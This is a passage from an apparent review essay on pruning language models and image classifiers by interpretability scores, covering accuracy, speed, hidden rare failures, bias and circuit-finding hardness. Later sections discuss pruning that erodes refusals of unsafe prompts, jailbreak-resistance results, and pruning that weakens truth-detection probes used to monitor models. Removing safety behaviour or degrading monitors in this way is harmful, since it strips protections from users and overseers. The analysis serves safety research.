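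where $X$ contains the layer's inputs and $H$ records how strongly they vary together. The closer one input comes to duplicating another, the closer the estimated damage comes to zero.

The table gives results for LLaMA-7B after each method removed half its weights. The tasks are seven standard tests of reading and common sense.

| Method | Average accuracy | Perplexity | Time to compute the scores |
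|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 60.0% | 5.68 | – |
| Weight size | 46.9% | 17.29 | – |
| SparseGPT | 54.9% | 7.22 | 203 seconds |
| Wanda | 54.2% | 7.26 | 0.54 seconds |
| Wanda, then retraining | 58.2% | 5.98 | 0.54 seconds, plus up to three days on four graphics cards |

Larger models lose less accuracy when pruned. Removing half of LLaMA-65B's weights with Wanda lowered its average accuracy by only 0.3 points. An interpretability score therefore has to beat methods that already work fairly well and take seconds or minutes.

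### Scores from taking parts out

Researchers used ablation to look for removable parts of networks before anyone pruned models with billions of weights. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) masked one attention head at a time in a translation model and in BERT, an early Google language model. In the part of the translation model that reads the source sentence, masking made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and for four of those it improved the translations. Voita and colleagues (2019) similarly concluded that specialised heads contribute most to a model's performance and the rest can be removed.

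Masking one head at a time doesn't show what happens when many are missing. To choose a whole set, Michel and colleagues gave each head a switch $\xi_h$, equal to 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and used the gradient to estimate how sensitive the loss is to that switch:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right|.$$

One forward and one backward pass on each text is enough to score every head. By removing the lowest-scoring heads first, the researchers could take out 20 per cent of the heads in the translation model and 40 per cent in BERT with no noticeable loss. Performance fell sharply when they removed more. One would expect a sudden fall if some heads seemed unnecessary only because others could do the same job. Removing heads in order of their gradient score also worked better than ordering them by the effect of masking each one separately.

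Other researchers have scored components by how much they contribute to the output. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) does this for individual neurons, one task at a time and without retraining, and reports better results than other pruning methods in most cases. In *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis* (2025), Malik, Seth and colleagues scored neurons in networks that classify X-rays, ultrasound pictures and other medical images. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique that traced wrong tokens back to their causes, and two similar methods. With relevance propagation, removing 30 per cent of the neurons lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average, and removing half lowered it by about 20. Results varied widely between designs. Image transformers often kept their accuracy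 with more than 65 per cent of neurons removed, while ResNet, another common design, mostly tolerated only 30 per cent. Malik and colleagues report no results for pruning by weight size or at random, so their figures show how far these networks can shrink, but not whether relevance was a good guide to what to remove.

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) makes a fuller comparison, using whole layers. The usual score for a layer, which takes little compute, is one minus the cosine similarity between the vectors that enter and leave it. A low score means that the layer hardly changes the direction of its input, but removing such a layer can still do damage because later layers can amplify a small change into a large one. In OLMo, an open language model, layer 16 had a very low score, yet removing it lowered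 accuracy by an average of 66 per cent across ten datasets.

Hinostroza and colleagues instead remove each layer and measure what happens:

$$R(\ell) = 1 - \frac{A_{-\ell} - r}{A - r}.$$

Here $A$ is the intact model's accuracy, $A_{-\ell}$ is its accuracy without layer $\ell$, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. If the model scores 70 per cent intact and 61 per cent without the layer, and guessing scores 25 per cent, then $R$ is $1 - 36/45 = 0.2$. They delete the layer with the lowest $R$ and rescore the remaining layers before choosing the next one, because removing one layer can change how much another matters.

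They used this method to remove a quarter of Llama-3-8B, the amount the engineer with the 12-gigabyte card needs to remove. When they chose the layers separately for each of eight tests, using training questions for that test, average accuracy fell from 70.0 to 67.5 per cent. With cosine similarity, it fell to 59.5 per cent. Scoring took an average of 4.6 hours, compared with 9 minutes for cosine similarity.

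The advantage depends on knowing what the model is for. A single pruned model for all eight tests scored 65.0 per cent when the researchers calibrated it on data from all of them, compared with 60.1 per cent for one pruned using cosine similarity. The score fell from 65.0 to 50.2 per cent when they calibrated on C4, a collection of general web text.

Retraining removed most of the difference. Models that had lost a quarter of their layers scored 60.5 after retraining if the researchers had chosen the layers by accuracy and 59.6 if they had used cosine similarity, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Even removing layers at random gave competitive results. The choice mattered much more once half the layers were gone, with scores of 42.2 for accuracy, 31.2 for cosine similarity and 20.5 for random removal. The researchers used the test results to choose when to stop retraining,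 which inflates the scores of all three methods. An engineer who wants to remove only a quarter of a model's layers and can retrain it has little reason to spend hours scoring layers.

### A causal score for single weights

Removing a whole head or layer also removes any useful weights in it. Sheth and colleagues try to avoid this by combining a head's causal score with the size of each weight. They start from $\Delta(h)$, the average rise in the model's loss when they mask head $h$, and convert it to a factor between 1 and 10:

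$$I(h) = 1 + 9\,\frac{\Delta(h) - \Delta_{\min}}{\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\min}}, \qquad S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot I(h).$$

They then set the lowest-scoring weights in the whole model to zero. Suppose masking the most important head raises the loss by 0.30 and masking the least important one doesn't change it. A weight of 0.02 in the first head scores 0.20, and a weight of 0.1 in the second scores only 0.10, so the larger weight is removed first. To reduce the influence of a few extreme examples, the researchers split the calibration problems into three groups and take the median score. Although the MLPs contain most of the weights, the researchers don't ablate them. They give each MLP weight the average factor of the attention heads in its layer.

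The table compares Wanda (first figure) with the causal score (second figure) on grade-school maths problems, yes-or-no questions and multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Weights removed | Maths (GSM8K) | Yes or no (StrategyQA) | Science (ARC-Challenge) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 79.5% | 69.5% | 81.1% | 6.23 |
| | 10% | 59.5 / 71.5 | 65.0 / 65.5 | 68.7 / 74.2 | 8.37 / 8.44 |
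| | 20% | 72.1 / 65.4 | 60.5 / 63.1 | 43.9 / 70.8 | 8.70 / 9.57 |
| | 50% | 1.7 / 0.5 | 51.7 / 6.9 | 8.5 / 30.1 | 55.6 / 428.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 42.9% | 64.3% | 55.2% | 6.20 |
| | 10% | 46.4 / 45.7 | 65.1 / 65.3 | 34.0 / 34.2 | 5.83 / 5.85 |
| | 20% | 43.6 / 44.4 | 63.8 / 64.8 | 34.9 / 33.4 | 5.89 / 5.93 |
| | 50% | 11.5 / 27.3 | 49.5 / 53.0 | 44.7 / 52.6 | 9.82 / 10.5 |

At 10 and 20 per cent, the causal score did better in 9 of 12 comparisons, though by one point or less in five of them. The largest gain was 27 points, on the science questions. At 50 per cent, Llama's performance collapsed under both methods. Sheth and colleagues blame their method's failure there on its crude treatment of the MLPs.

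Several of these figures look unreliable. With Wanda, Llama did better at maths after losing 20 per cent of its weights than after losing 10. A score of 6.9 per cent on yes-or-no questions is far below chance, so the model must often have failed to answer in the required form, and some of the other differences may have the same cause. Wanda also did surprisingly badly. Removing 10 per cent of the weights with it lowered Llama-3-8B's maths score by 20 points, while in Wanda's original tests removing 50 per cent lowered LLaMA-7B's average score by less than 6. The models and tasks differ, but a baseline this weak is easier to beat. The table gives no margins of error, and Sheth and colleagues did not run SparseGPT. The results justify testing causal scores further, but they don't establish that such scores are better.

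### Which tokens to score

A causal score measures how much the loss rises on a chosen set of tokens. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) shows that the choice of tokens can ruin the pruned model. Mishra tested four models that reason step by step before answering. Two were DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, trained to imitate a larger reasoning model. The other two were ordinary Qwen2.5 instruction models of matching sizes.

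The answer tokens in a maths problem are too easy to predict to be useful for ranking most heads. A model has usually already written the answer at the end of its reasoning, so it only has to copy it into the official answer, and masking most heads changes almost nothing. In the smaller DeepSeek model, the loss on answer tokens was 0.00065, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.9 per cent for the right token. A single head held 97 per cent of the total importance in that model and 99.6 per cent in the larger one, which left the other heads in a nearly arbitrary order.

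Mishra removed heads using this answer-token score and, separately, a score based on the reasoning tokens. For each model, he removed the number of heads that roughly halved accuracy on GSM8K when chosen by the reasoning-token score. The table shows how many more points of accuracy each model lost when he chose the same number of heads by the answer-token score.

| Model | Heads removed | Extra loss from scoring answer tokens | 95% interval | Repetitions |
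|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 40 of 336 | 27.6 points | 18.8 to 37.3 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 44 of 336 | 32.2 points | 26.4 to 38.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 118 of 784 | −1.1 points | −18.6 to 21.2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 118 of 784 | 20.5 points | −7.4 to 38.4 | 3 |

In the two small models, pruning based on scores from the answer tokens lost nearly all the accuracy that pruning with the other score had preserved. This happened in all five repetitions, each with a fresh sample of calibration problems. The 7B results are inconclusive. In the larger DeepSeek model, the differences in the three repetitions were −7.2, +22.8 and −18.8 points.

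Easy copying can't be the whole problem. In a control experiment, Mishra also scored the answer tokens with the reasoning deleted from the text, so the model could no longer copy the answer. The loss on those tokens was then substantial, but pruning by this score was just as harmful. The heads that help a model guess an answer directly may not be the ones it needs to work the answer out.

He had also preregistered a prediction that pruning by answer tokens would do the most harm in the models where one head dominated the score. The four models showed the opposite relationship, with a rank correlation of −0.80, but four points are too few to be conclusive, particularly when two of them are so uncertain.

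Ranking heads by the size of their weights was even worse, leaving all four models with accuracy at or near zero. Here a causal score clearly beats a simple one, as long as the engineer measures it on the right tokens. Mishra did not try Wanda or SparseGPT, which score individual weights.

He recommends judging pruned models by accuracy instead of perplexity, because the two can disagree. In the 7B Qwen model, pruning by answer tokens gave lower loss on reasoning text but also lower accuracy. In the 7B DeepSeek model, the answer-token score did slightly better on both measures. In the smaller DeepSeek model, the loss on reasoning tokens was 3.18 higher, equivalent to 24 times the perplexity, although he says in his abstract that perplexity barely moved. Only the 7B Qwen model therefore shows the disagreement, and its accuracy result is inconclusive. Sheth and colleagues provide some support,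 since at 20 per cent removal their Llama model had a higher perplexity than the one pruned with Wanda but scored 27 percentage points higher on the science questions. Testing accuracy on the intended task is easy enough that an engineer should do it anyway.

### How small a part can have a score

Removing individual neurons would be more precise than removing whole heads, but Mishra found that scores for neurons mean very little in the smaller DeepSeek model, which has 250,880 of them. Ablating one neuron typically changed the loss by 0.000024, while rounding errors alone could change it by 0.0001.

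To check whether the scores were reproducible, he computed them separately on two halves of the calibration data and measured the correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Neurons ablated together | Correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

The ranking became reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons. Each neuron in this model has about 4,600 weights, so a group of 100 has about 460,000. That is similar to the number removed with each head, which may help explain why scores for heads are measurable.

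Adding up individual scores doesn't give the score of a group either. Mishra ablated 50 groups of 100 neurons. The loss rose for 45 of the groups, but the sum of the individual effects was negative for all 50, which would mean that removing the neurons lowers the loss. He concludes that the effects of single neurons cancel out. But the individual effects are smaller than the rounding error, so a slight bias in each measurement could also add up to a false total. Either way, an engineer can't reliably identify neurons to remove by testing them one at a time.

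The engineer also can't easily separate the neurons a model uses for reasoning from those it uses for everything. Mishra subtracted each neuron's importance on other text from its importance for reasoning. Ablating the 1 per cent of neurons with the largest difference raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42. Ablating the 1 per cent that were most important for reasoning before the subtraction raised it by 0.70, and ablating random groups raised it by less than 0.1. To preserve reasoning, the engineer should therefore protect the generally important neurons.

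### What the removal saves

The smaller DeepSeek model lost half its accuracy when Mishra removed 40 of its 336 heads, even with the better score. That is 12 per cent of the heads, but a far smaller share of the weights. The model has 28 layers with 12 heads each, and each head works with 128 numbers, so the vectors passing through the model contain $12 \times 128 = 1{,}536$ numbers. Removing a head deletes one block of weights that reads from these vectors and another that writes back to them. The weights for keys and values, which several heads share, stay in place. The saving is

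$$40 \times 2 \times 128 \times 1{,}536 \approx 15.7 \text{ million weights},$$

or about 1 per cent of 1.5 billion. At two bytes per weight, the engineer would save 31 megabytes out of 3 gigabytes and lose half the model's accuracy in maths.

Heads are the parts that interpretability researchers can score most convincingly, but they offer the smallest saving in this model. Removing all 336 would save only 9 per cent. The MLPs contain about three quarters of the weights ($28 \times 3 \times 1{,}536 \times 8{,}960 \approx 1.16$ billion), so a large reduction has to come from them or from whole layers.

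Removing many of a model's weights may not make it faster. A graphics card multiplies large blocks of numbers at once, and multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. Unstructured pruning, as in Wanda and SparseGPT, scatters zeros throughout the blocks, so the card does the same work unless it has special software. The file also shrinks by less than the share of weights removed, because it must include the positions of the remaining weights. If half of the 16-bit weights are removed and one extra bit per position marks the gaps, the file shrinks to $(8+1)/16$, or 56 per cent, of its original size.

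Structured pruning removes whole heads, neurons or layers and leaves smaller blocks that any hardware can process faster. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (2021) reports that BERT runs faster each time more heads are removed, and that it matters little which layers they come from. 2:4 pruning is a compromise that removes two of every four neighbouring weights. Nvidia's graphics cards since the Ampere generation can skip zeros in this regular pattern.

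| What the researchers removed | Hardware | Measured speed (unpruned model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the weights of OPT-2.7B, unstructured | Ordinary processor with special software | 1.82 |
| Half the weights of LLaMA-65B, 2:4 | Graphics card | 1.54 to 1.63, in single layers |
| Half the weights of LLaMA-7B, 2:4 | Graphics card | 1.24 |
| Half the heads of BERT, one text at a time | Graphics card | 1.02 |
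| Half the heads of BERT, 16 texts at a time | Graphics card | 1.18 |

These measurements come from Frantar and Alistarh, Sun and colleagues, and Michel and colleagues. They date from 2019 and 2023, and newer hardware may give different results. In theory, 2:4 pruning doubles the speed of the multiplications, but it made LLaMA-7B only 1.24 times as fast, partly because a model also does work that pruning doesn't affect. Attention makes up about a third of BERT, so half of its attention heads account for about a sixth of its weights. The gain with 16 texts is about what one would expect from removing a sixth of the weights, and the gain with one text is within the margin of error.

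The regular pattern also lowers accuracy. LLaMA-7B scored 54.2 per cent after Wanda removed half its weights without a fixed pattern and 48.5 per cent after 2:4 pruning, although retraining raised the second figure to 56.2. An ordinary smaller model can also be more accurate than a pruned one, so engineers should compare the two. LLaMA-65B scored 62.8 per cent after 2:4 pruning without retraining, while the unpruned LLaMA-30B scored 65.4 with slightly fewer weights than the pruned model keeps.

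Causal scores work poorly with the pruning formats that make models faster. Sheth and colleagues set weights to zero anywhere in the network, so their models would run no faster on an ordinary graphics card, and the researchers did not measure speed. When they removed whole heads instead, the results were fragile. Switching to 2:4 pruning would defeat the purpose of the score, because it removes two weights from every group of four, however important the head is. Mishra makes this point about methods that protect heads.

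If memory is the only problem, the engineer can store each weight less precisely. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16 would shrink her eight billion weights from 16 gigabytes to 4 without any pruning. She can also combine this with pruning. Frantar and Alistarh compared versions of OPT-175B that take up the same space. Removing half the weights and storing the rest in 4 bits gave a perplexity of 8.29, which is better than the 8.68 they got by keeping all the weights in 3 bits.

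### Using what a head does

All these scores estimate how much a part matters. Knowing what a head does can save memory without removing any weights. As a language model writes, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token, so that its heads can refer back to them. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, each token takes up

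$$32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}.$$

A text of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 13 gigabytes, more than the engineer's card can hold even before she loads the model.

In *DuoAttention*, Xiao and colleagues (2024) reduced this store by dividing the heads into two kinds. Retrieval heads draw relevant information from anywhere in the text. Streaming heads attend mainly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so they don't need the keys and values in between. The team distinguished the two by measuring how much the model's output changed when a head could no longer attend to the middle of a long text. Keeping the full store only for retrieval heads cut memory use by a factor of up to 2.55 in models where every head has its own keys and values, and up to 1.67 in models like Llama-3-8B, where heads share them.

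An ordinary importance score would not have revealed this saving, because masking a streaming head may badly damage the model even though the head can work with a small fraction of the stored text.

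## What does a pruned network lose that its test score hides?

An engineer who tests her pruned model on the tasks she cares about gets an average, and an average can hide a complete failure on rare inputs. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of all requests depends on one attention head. Removing the head changes the model's overall accuracy by

$$A - A_{-h} = q\,(a - a_{-h}) \le q,$$

where $a$ and $a_{-h}$ are the accuracies on those particular requests with and without the head. If $q$ is 0.1 per cent, the average can fall by at most 0.1 points, even if the model now fails every one of those requests. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so nobody would notice. A service that handles a million requests a day could have 1,000 new failures a day.

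Scoring the head before removing it may not reveal its importance. If masking it raises the loss by 5 on the rare requests, which are one in a thousand, and by nothing on the others, the average rise is 0.005. Another head whose masking raises the loss by 0.01 on every request scores twice as high, so the engineer would delete the critical head first. She might not even measure the 0.005, because a calibration set of 300 requests has a 74 per cent chance of containing none of the rare ones ($0.999^{300} \approx 0.74$), and the critical head would then score zero.

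### Images on which the networks disagree

In 2019, Hooker reported that pruned image classifiers did disproportionately badly on a small set of images, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues asked whether this damage fell more heavily on some groups of people than on others.

The researchers trained small networks to classify celebrities in photographs as blond or not blond. Two networks trained in the same way will disagree on some images by chance, so the researchers trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. For each image, they took the most common answer in each group, then collected the images on which the two answers differed.

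| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Images with a different usual answer | Pruned networks' accuracy on those images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | – | – |
| 50% | 94.8% | 638 | 50.6% |
| 90% | 94.1% | 3,229 | 50.4% |
| 95% | 93.4% | 5,057 | 45.6% |
| 99% | 91.0% | 8,754 | 39.8% |

The low accuracy in the last column is partly due to how the images were selected. The question has only two answers, so when the two groups of networks disagree, one of them must be wrong. An accuracy near 50 per cent suggests that pruning corrected about as many answers on these images as it spoiled. The third column is more informative. Removing half the weights changed the usual answer on 638 images, even though overall accuracy rose slightly.

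Networks with 95 per cent of their weights pruned wrongly labelled men as blond 49.5 per cent more often than unpruned networks did. For everyone else, this mistake became only 6.3 per cent more common. Hooker and colleagues link the difference to the training data, in which 0.85 per cent of images show blond men and 14 per cent show other blond people. They conclude that pruning sacrifices rare features to preserve overall performance.

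Their figures support this less clearly than the 49.5 per cent suggests, because that is a relative increase from a very low rate. The share of non-blond men labelled blond rose from 0.93 to about 1.4 per cent. The opposite mistake, failing to recognise a blond person, became 8 per cent more common for men and 40 per cent more common for everyone else. Total errors rose by nearly a quarter in both groups. Age made a bigger difference among men. Errors rose by 49 per cent for older men and 8 per cent for younger ones. The unpruned networks already missed 63 per cent of blond men, so much of the harm to this rare group came before pruning.

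### Confidence and explanations

Accuracy also doesn't measure how sure a model is of its answers. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed attention layers one at a time from five language models with 4 to 8 billion weights, starting with the layers that changed their input least. They removed up to 16 of the 32 or 36 attention layers and tested the models on eight datasets. Removing eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than 6 points.

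A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. To measure this, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. A model that is always 90 per cent confident and right 70 per cent of the time scores 0.20, and a perfectly calibrated model scores 0. By the researchers' count, pruning worsened calibration in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and the changes often didn't follow the changes in accuracy. If a service passes uncertain answers to a person, its threshold for doing so may therefore stop working after pruning, even if accuracy holds up.

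The main exceptions were the two Qwen models, whose calibration improved on tests of whether a text is positive or negative. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that the models' confidence fell along with their accuracy, which can narrow the gap between the two measures. Better calibration after pruning therefore doesn't prove that the model is unharmed.

The researchers also tested LIME and Kernel SHAP, two programs that explain a model's answer by ranking the words in the prompt by their estimated influence on it. An explanation is faithful if the highest-ranked words did influence the answer. One test is to delete those words and measure how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. A larger fall suggests a more faithful explanation. The table shows this fall for LIME's explanations of Llama-3-8B's answers to a set of yes-or-no questions.

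| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.1% | 0.384 |
| 1 | 82.0% | 0.088 |
| 4 | 82.2% | 0.342 |
| 8 | 82.3% | 0.336 |
| 12 | 80.0% | 0.333 |
| 16 | 80.7% | 0.373 |

Removing one layer left accuracy unchanged but cut the faithfulness measure by three quarters. Removing three more layers reversed most of that drop, which is hard to explain if damage accumulates with each layer removed. Across all models, datasets and both programs, the researchers counted 67 of 80 cases in which explanations became less faithful, but for Llama-3 this happened in only half the cases.

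Part of this decline may come from the measure. Pruned models tend to be less confident to begin with, so their confidence can't fall as far when words are removed. A second test, which keeps only the highest-ranked words and checks whether the model remains confident, often gave better results after pruning. The explanations also matched the words that human annotators considered relevant nearly as well as before, so a person reading them would probably not notice if they had become less faithful.

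### Refusals and truthfulness

Refusing dangerous requests is rarely needed, like the function in the invented example, because nearly all real conversations are harmless. The usual calibration data, general web text, may contain little that calls for a refusal. A developer who tests a pruned model only on reading and mathematics would not learn whether it still refuses such requests.

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed whole layers from four small models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The unpruned models refused between 66 and 97 per cent of unsafe prompts, and the pruned ones between 29 and 51 per cent. An ordinary test would have revealed the damage to these models, though, because their scores in mathematics and in calling software tools fell to almost nothing. The researchers counted refusals by looking for typical phrases and didn't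 judge whether the other answers were harmful, so some of those answers may have been nonsense rather than dangerous help.

Their retraining results show better how a score can hide the loss. The original Qwen model refused 97 per cent of unsafe prompts and 51 per cent of harmless ones. After pruning and retraining on a mixture without safety examples, it refused 50 per cent and 6 per cent. The benchmark averages the share of unsafe prompts refused with the share of harmless prompts answered, which gives

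$$\frac{97 + 49}{2} = 73 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{50 + 94}{2} = 72.$$

The two models have almost the same score, but the second complies with half the unsafe prompts and the first with almost none. Dhoka and colleagues recommend reporting the two rates separately. Retraining on an even mixture that included safety examples largely restored the original behaviour, including the tendency to refuse harmless requests.

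Pruning can also leave a model safer. In *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026), a version of Llama-2 with half its weights removed resisted 91.6 per cent of 2,250 jailbreak attempts. The unpruned model resisted 90.2 per cent with a prompt reminding it to be safe. The method was designed to improve safety, so ordinary pruning may not do the same. The method also achieved little on Vicuna, another open model, which resisted only 6.3 per cent of the attempts after pruning.

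Other researchers have deliberately removed weights that contribute to harmful answers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports fewer harmful answers after such pruning. Refusals became more common in models with safety training and less common in models without it, so a developer can't judge from the refusal rate alone whether a model has become less harmful. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), removing 3 per cent of the weights in one uniform pass made answers only modestly safer and cut the model's usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70. Removing selected weights in several rounds gave a better balance of safety and usefulness.

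Pruning may also weaken the tools developers use to monitor a model. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda, then trained new probes on the pruned model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. These probes were less accurate than probes on the original model for every dataset they tried. Because the probes were new, the loss wasn't just a mismatch between an old probe and a changed network. A developer who relies on a probe should therefore retest it after pruning, and retraining it may not restore its accuracy.

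### Protecting a rare function

If a developer knows which rare function she wants to keep, she can include it in the scores. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, tried this with refusals. Their method chooses what to leave out afresh for each batch of prompts. Beforehand, they recorded how active each channel (one of the numbers passed between parts of a layer) was on harmless and harmful prompts. When a new batch produces activity closer to the harmful record, the method keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts. (The condition printed in the paper would do the opposite, presumably by mistake.)

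With 30 per cent of its channels removed, the protected Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57 per cent of test prompts from a collection of jailbreaks. When the researchers pruned the model by an ordinary importance score without the protection, it refused 38 per cent. It refused 32 per cent when they removed channels at random, so the score alone did little to preserve refusals. The protected model's decisions also matched the unpruned model's more often, 74 per cent of the time compared with 62 per cent, so it wasn't just refusing everything. The paper's text and table give different values for some of these figures, but the protected model does better in both.

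This is the most direct evidence that internal measurements can protect a rare function, but it doesn't show that protecting the function requires understanding it. Patel and colleagues assume that the channels most active on harmful prompts include those that produce refusals, and they don't test this by ablation. The benefit may come simply from scoring channels on the right inputs, which an engineer could also do by adding harmful prompts to Wanda's calibration data. Patel and colleagues did not try this baseline. Hinostroza and colleagues found that accuracy after layer pruning depended heavily on the calibration data, which makes the choice of inputs a serious alternative explanation. Patel and colleagues also report no tests of ordinary abilities, so the effect of protecting refusals on those abilities is unknown.

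The place where information is easiest to read can be a poor guide to which weights to keep, as it was for editing facts. Fu and colleagues first tried to protect truth detection by keeping more weights in the middle layers, where true and false statements were easiest to tell apart. The probes became less accurate than with uniform pruning. To keep the total the same, the method had removed more weights from the early layers, and the researchers think some of these were important. Their second version also kept more of the early weights, and probe accuracy reached 88 per cent with half the weights removed.

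Malik and colleagues make the broader claim that, in their medical image classifiers, scoring neurons on a varied sample of images preserves those needed for unusual cases. But they report only average accuracy, which can't show this. They also scored neurons on just 10 images per class, and a feature that appears in 1 per cent of a class has about a 90 per cent chance of being absent from such a sample ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$). Choosing images from different clusters did not clearly help, since average accuracy held up about as well with randomly chosen images.

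Another approach is to make the function less fragile before pruning. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, start from evidence that safety training can depend on a small share of a model's components. They retrain the model so that its safe behaviour relies on more of the network, and report that this made it much more resistant to attacks that remove components, while largely preserving its general abilities. They tested deliberate attacks, so we don't yet know whether the retraining also protects refusals during ordinary compression. Retraining also limits pruning somewhat, because spreading a function across more components leaves fewer that an engineer can remove without affecting it.

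The researchers who protected refusals or truth detection chose those functions in advance. An engineer who doesn't know what to look for can use the comparison that Hooker and colleagues propose. She runs the original and pruned models on many real inputs and examines the cases where they disagree most, which requires neither labels nor access to the network's internals. In Hooker and colleagues' face data, rare features were overrepresented in these cases. In the invented example, about 1,000 of a million past requests would depend on the missing head. The engineer would have to pick these out from many harmless differences in wording, and she would still miss any function that none of the past requests had used.

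## Can a procedure guarantee that its answer is correct and unique?

Comparing the original and pruned models on past requests can reveal some of what pruning broke, but it can't prove that nothing else is broken. That would require a procedure whose answers come with a proof. A developer who wants to stop a harmful behaviour would also want to know whether the circuit she has found is the only one that produces it.

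The most direct way to prove that an answer is correct and unique is to test every possible answer. The smaller DeepSeek model that Mishra pruned has 336 attention heads, so there are $2^{336}$, or about $10^{101}$, sets of heads to test. A computer testing a billion sets a second since the Big Bang would have tested only about $4 \times 10^{26}$.

A problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy to solve. There are astronomically many routes between two cities, yet a satnav finds the shortest in moments because it can rule out most of them without trying them. The amount of computation needed to find circuits therefore depends on whether most candidate circuits can be ruled out in a similar way.

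### Why most requests are hard

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$. At $n^2$ steps, doubling the size multiplies the work by four. Trying every subset of $n$ neurons takes $2^n$ steps, so each extra neuron doubles the work. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nearly all computer scientists believe no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems, although nobody has proved it.

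Adolfi and colleagues prove that many circuit-finding problems are NP-hard by showing that a fast circuit finder could also solve the clique problem, which is known to be NP-hard. In this problem, we are given a list of who knows whom and must find $k$ people who all know one another. They turn the list into a network with one neuron for each person and one for each pair of acquaintances. An input neuron activates all the person neurons. A pair neuron fires only if the neurons for both people are on, and the output fires only if at least $k(k-1)/2$ pair neurons fire, which is the number of pairs among $k$ people.

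For $k = 3$, the output needs three pair neurons. Three pairs can involve as few as three people only if those three all know one another. The three pair neurons, one neuron for each person, and the input and output neurons then form a circuit of eight. A circuit of this size exists exactly when the list contains three people who all know one another. Such a trio is easy to find, but finding a group of $k$ people who all know one another becomes intractable as $k$ grows.

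Looking only for small circuits or using shallow networks doesn't keep the explosion under control, because the search is fixed-parameter intractable. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the explosive part of the work depends only on some quantity $k$ that stays small in practice. A method that takes $2^k \times n$ steps, for instance, needs about a million when $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$. Fixed-parameter intractable problems have no such method, again assuming a widely held conjecture. Trying every group of ten among 1,000 people, for example, would take more than $10^{23}$ steps. The network in the proof always has four layers, one input and one output, and the circuit's size depends only on $k$, so limiting any of these leaves the search intractable.

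Accepting a rough answer doesn't help much either. For sufficient, necessary and patched circuits, and for ablation and clamping sets, Adolfi and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee an answer within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage the user chooses. They also rule out fast methods that are wrong in only a few cases, fast methods that are right with high probability, and methods that are always right and usually fast. An efficient method that always came within twice the smallest size might still exist for sufficient circuits, but the proofs exclude every fixed multiple for necessary circuits.

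| Request | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit within a size limit | Hard | Harder still |
| Minimal sufficient circuit within a size limit | Hard | Hard |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Efficient | Unknown |
| Ablation set, clamping set or patched circuit within a size limit | Hard | Hard |
| Quasi-minimal patched circuit of any size | Efficient | Unknown |
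| Necessary circuit within a size limit | Hard | Hard |
| Robustness to losing a given number of units | Hard | Hard |
| Concept-selective neurons | Efficient | Unknown |

Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether it is hard to find a minimal sufficient circuit when its size doesn't matter.

The two columns differ because global answers are harder to check. For a known input, you can check a proposed sufficient circuit by running it once and comparing its output with the network's. An efficient translation turns this kind of search into satisfiability, the problem of finding yes-or-no values that meet a list of conditions. Satisfiability is NP-hard too, but existing programs solve many large cases, so they might also find circuits. For a global claim, the circuit must agree with the network on every possible input, and an image of 784 black-or-white pixels has about $10^{236}$ versions. Adolfi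 and colleagues prove that the global search belongs to a higher class of difficulty, for which the translation isn't available. They think this partly explains why circuits that match a model on a test set often fail on other inputs.

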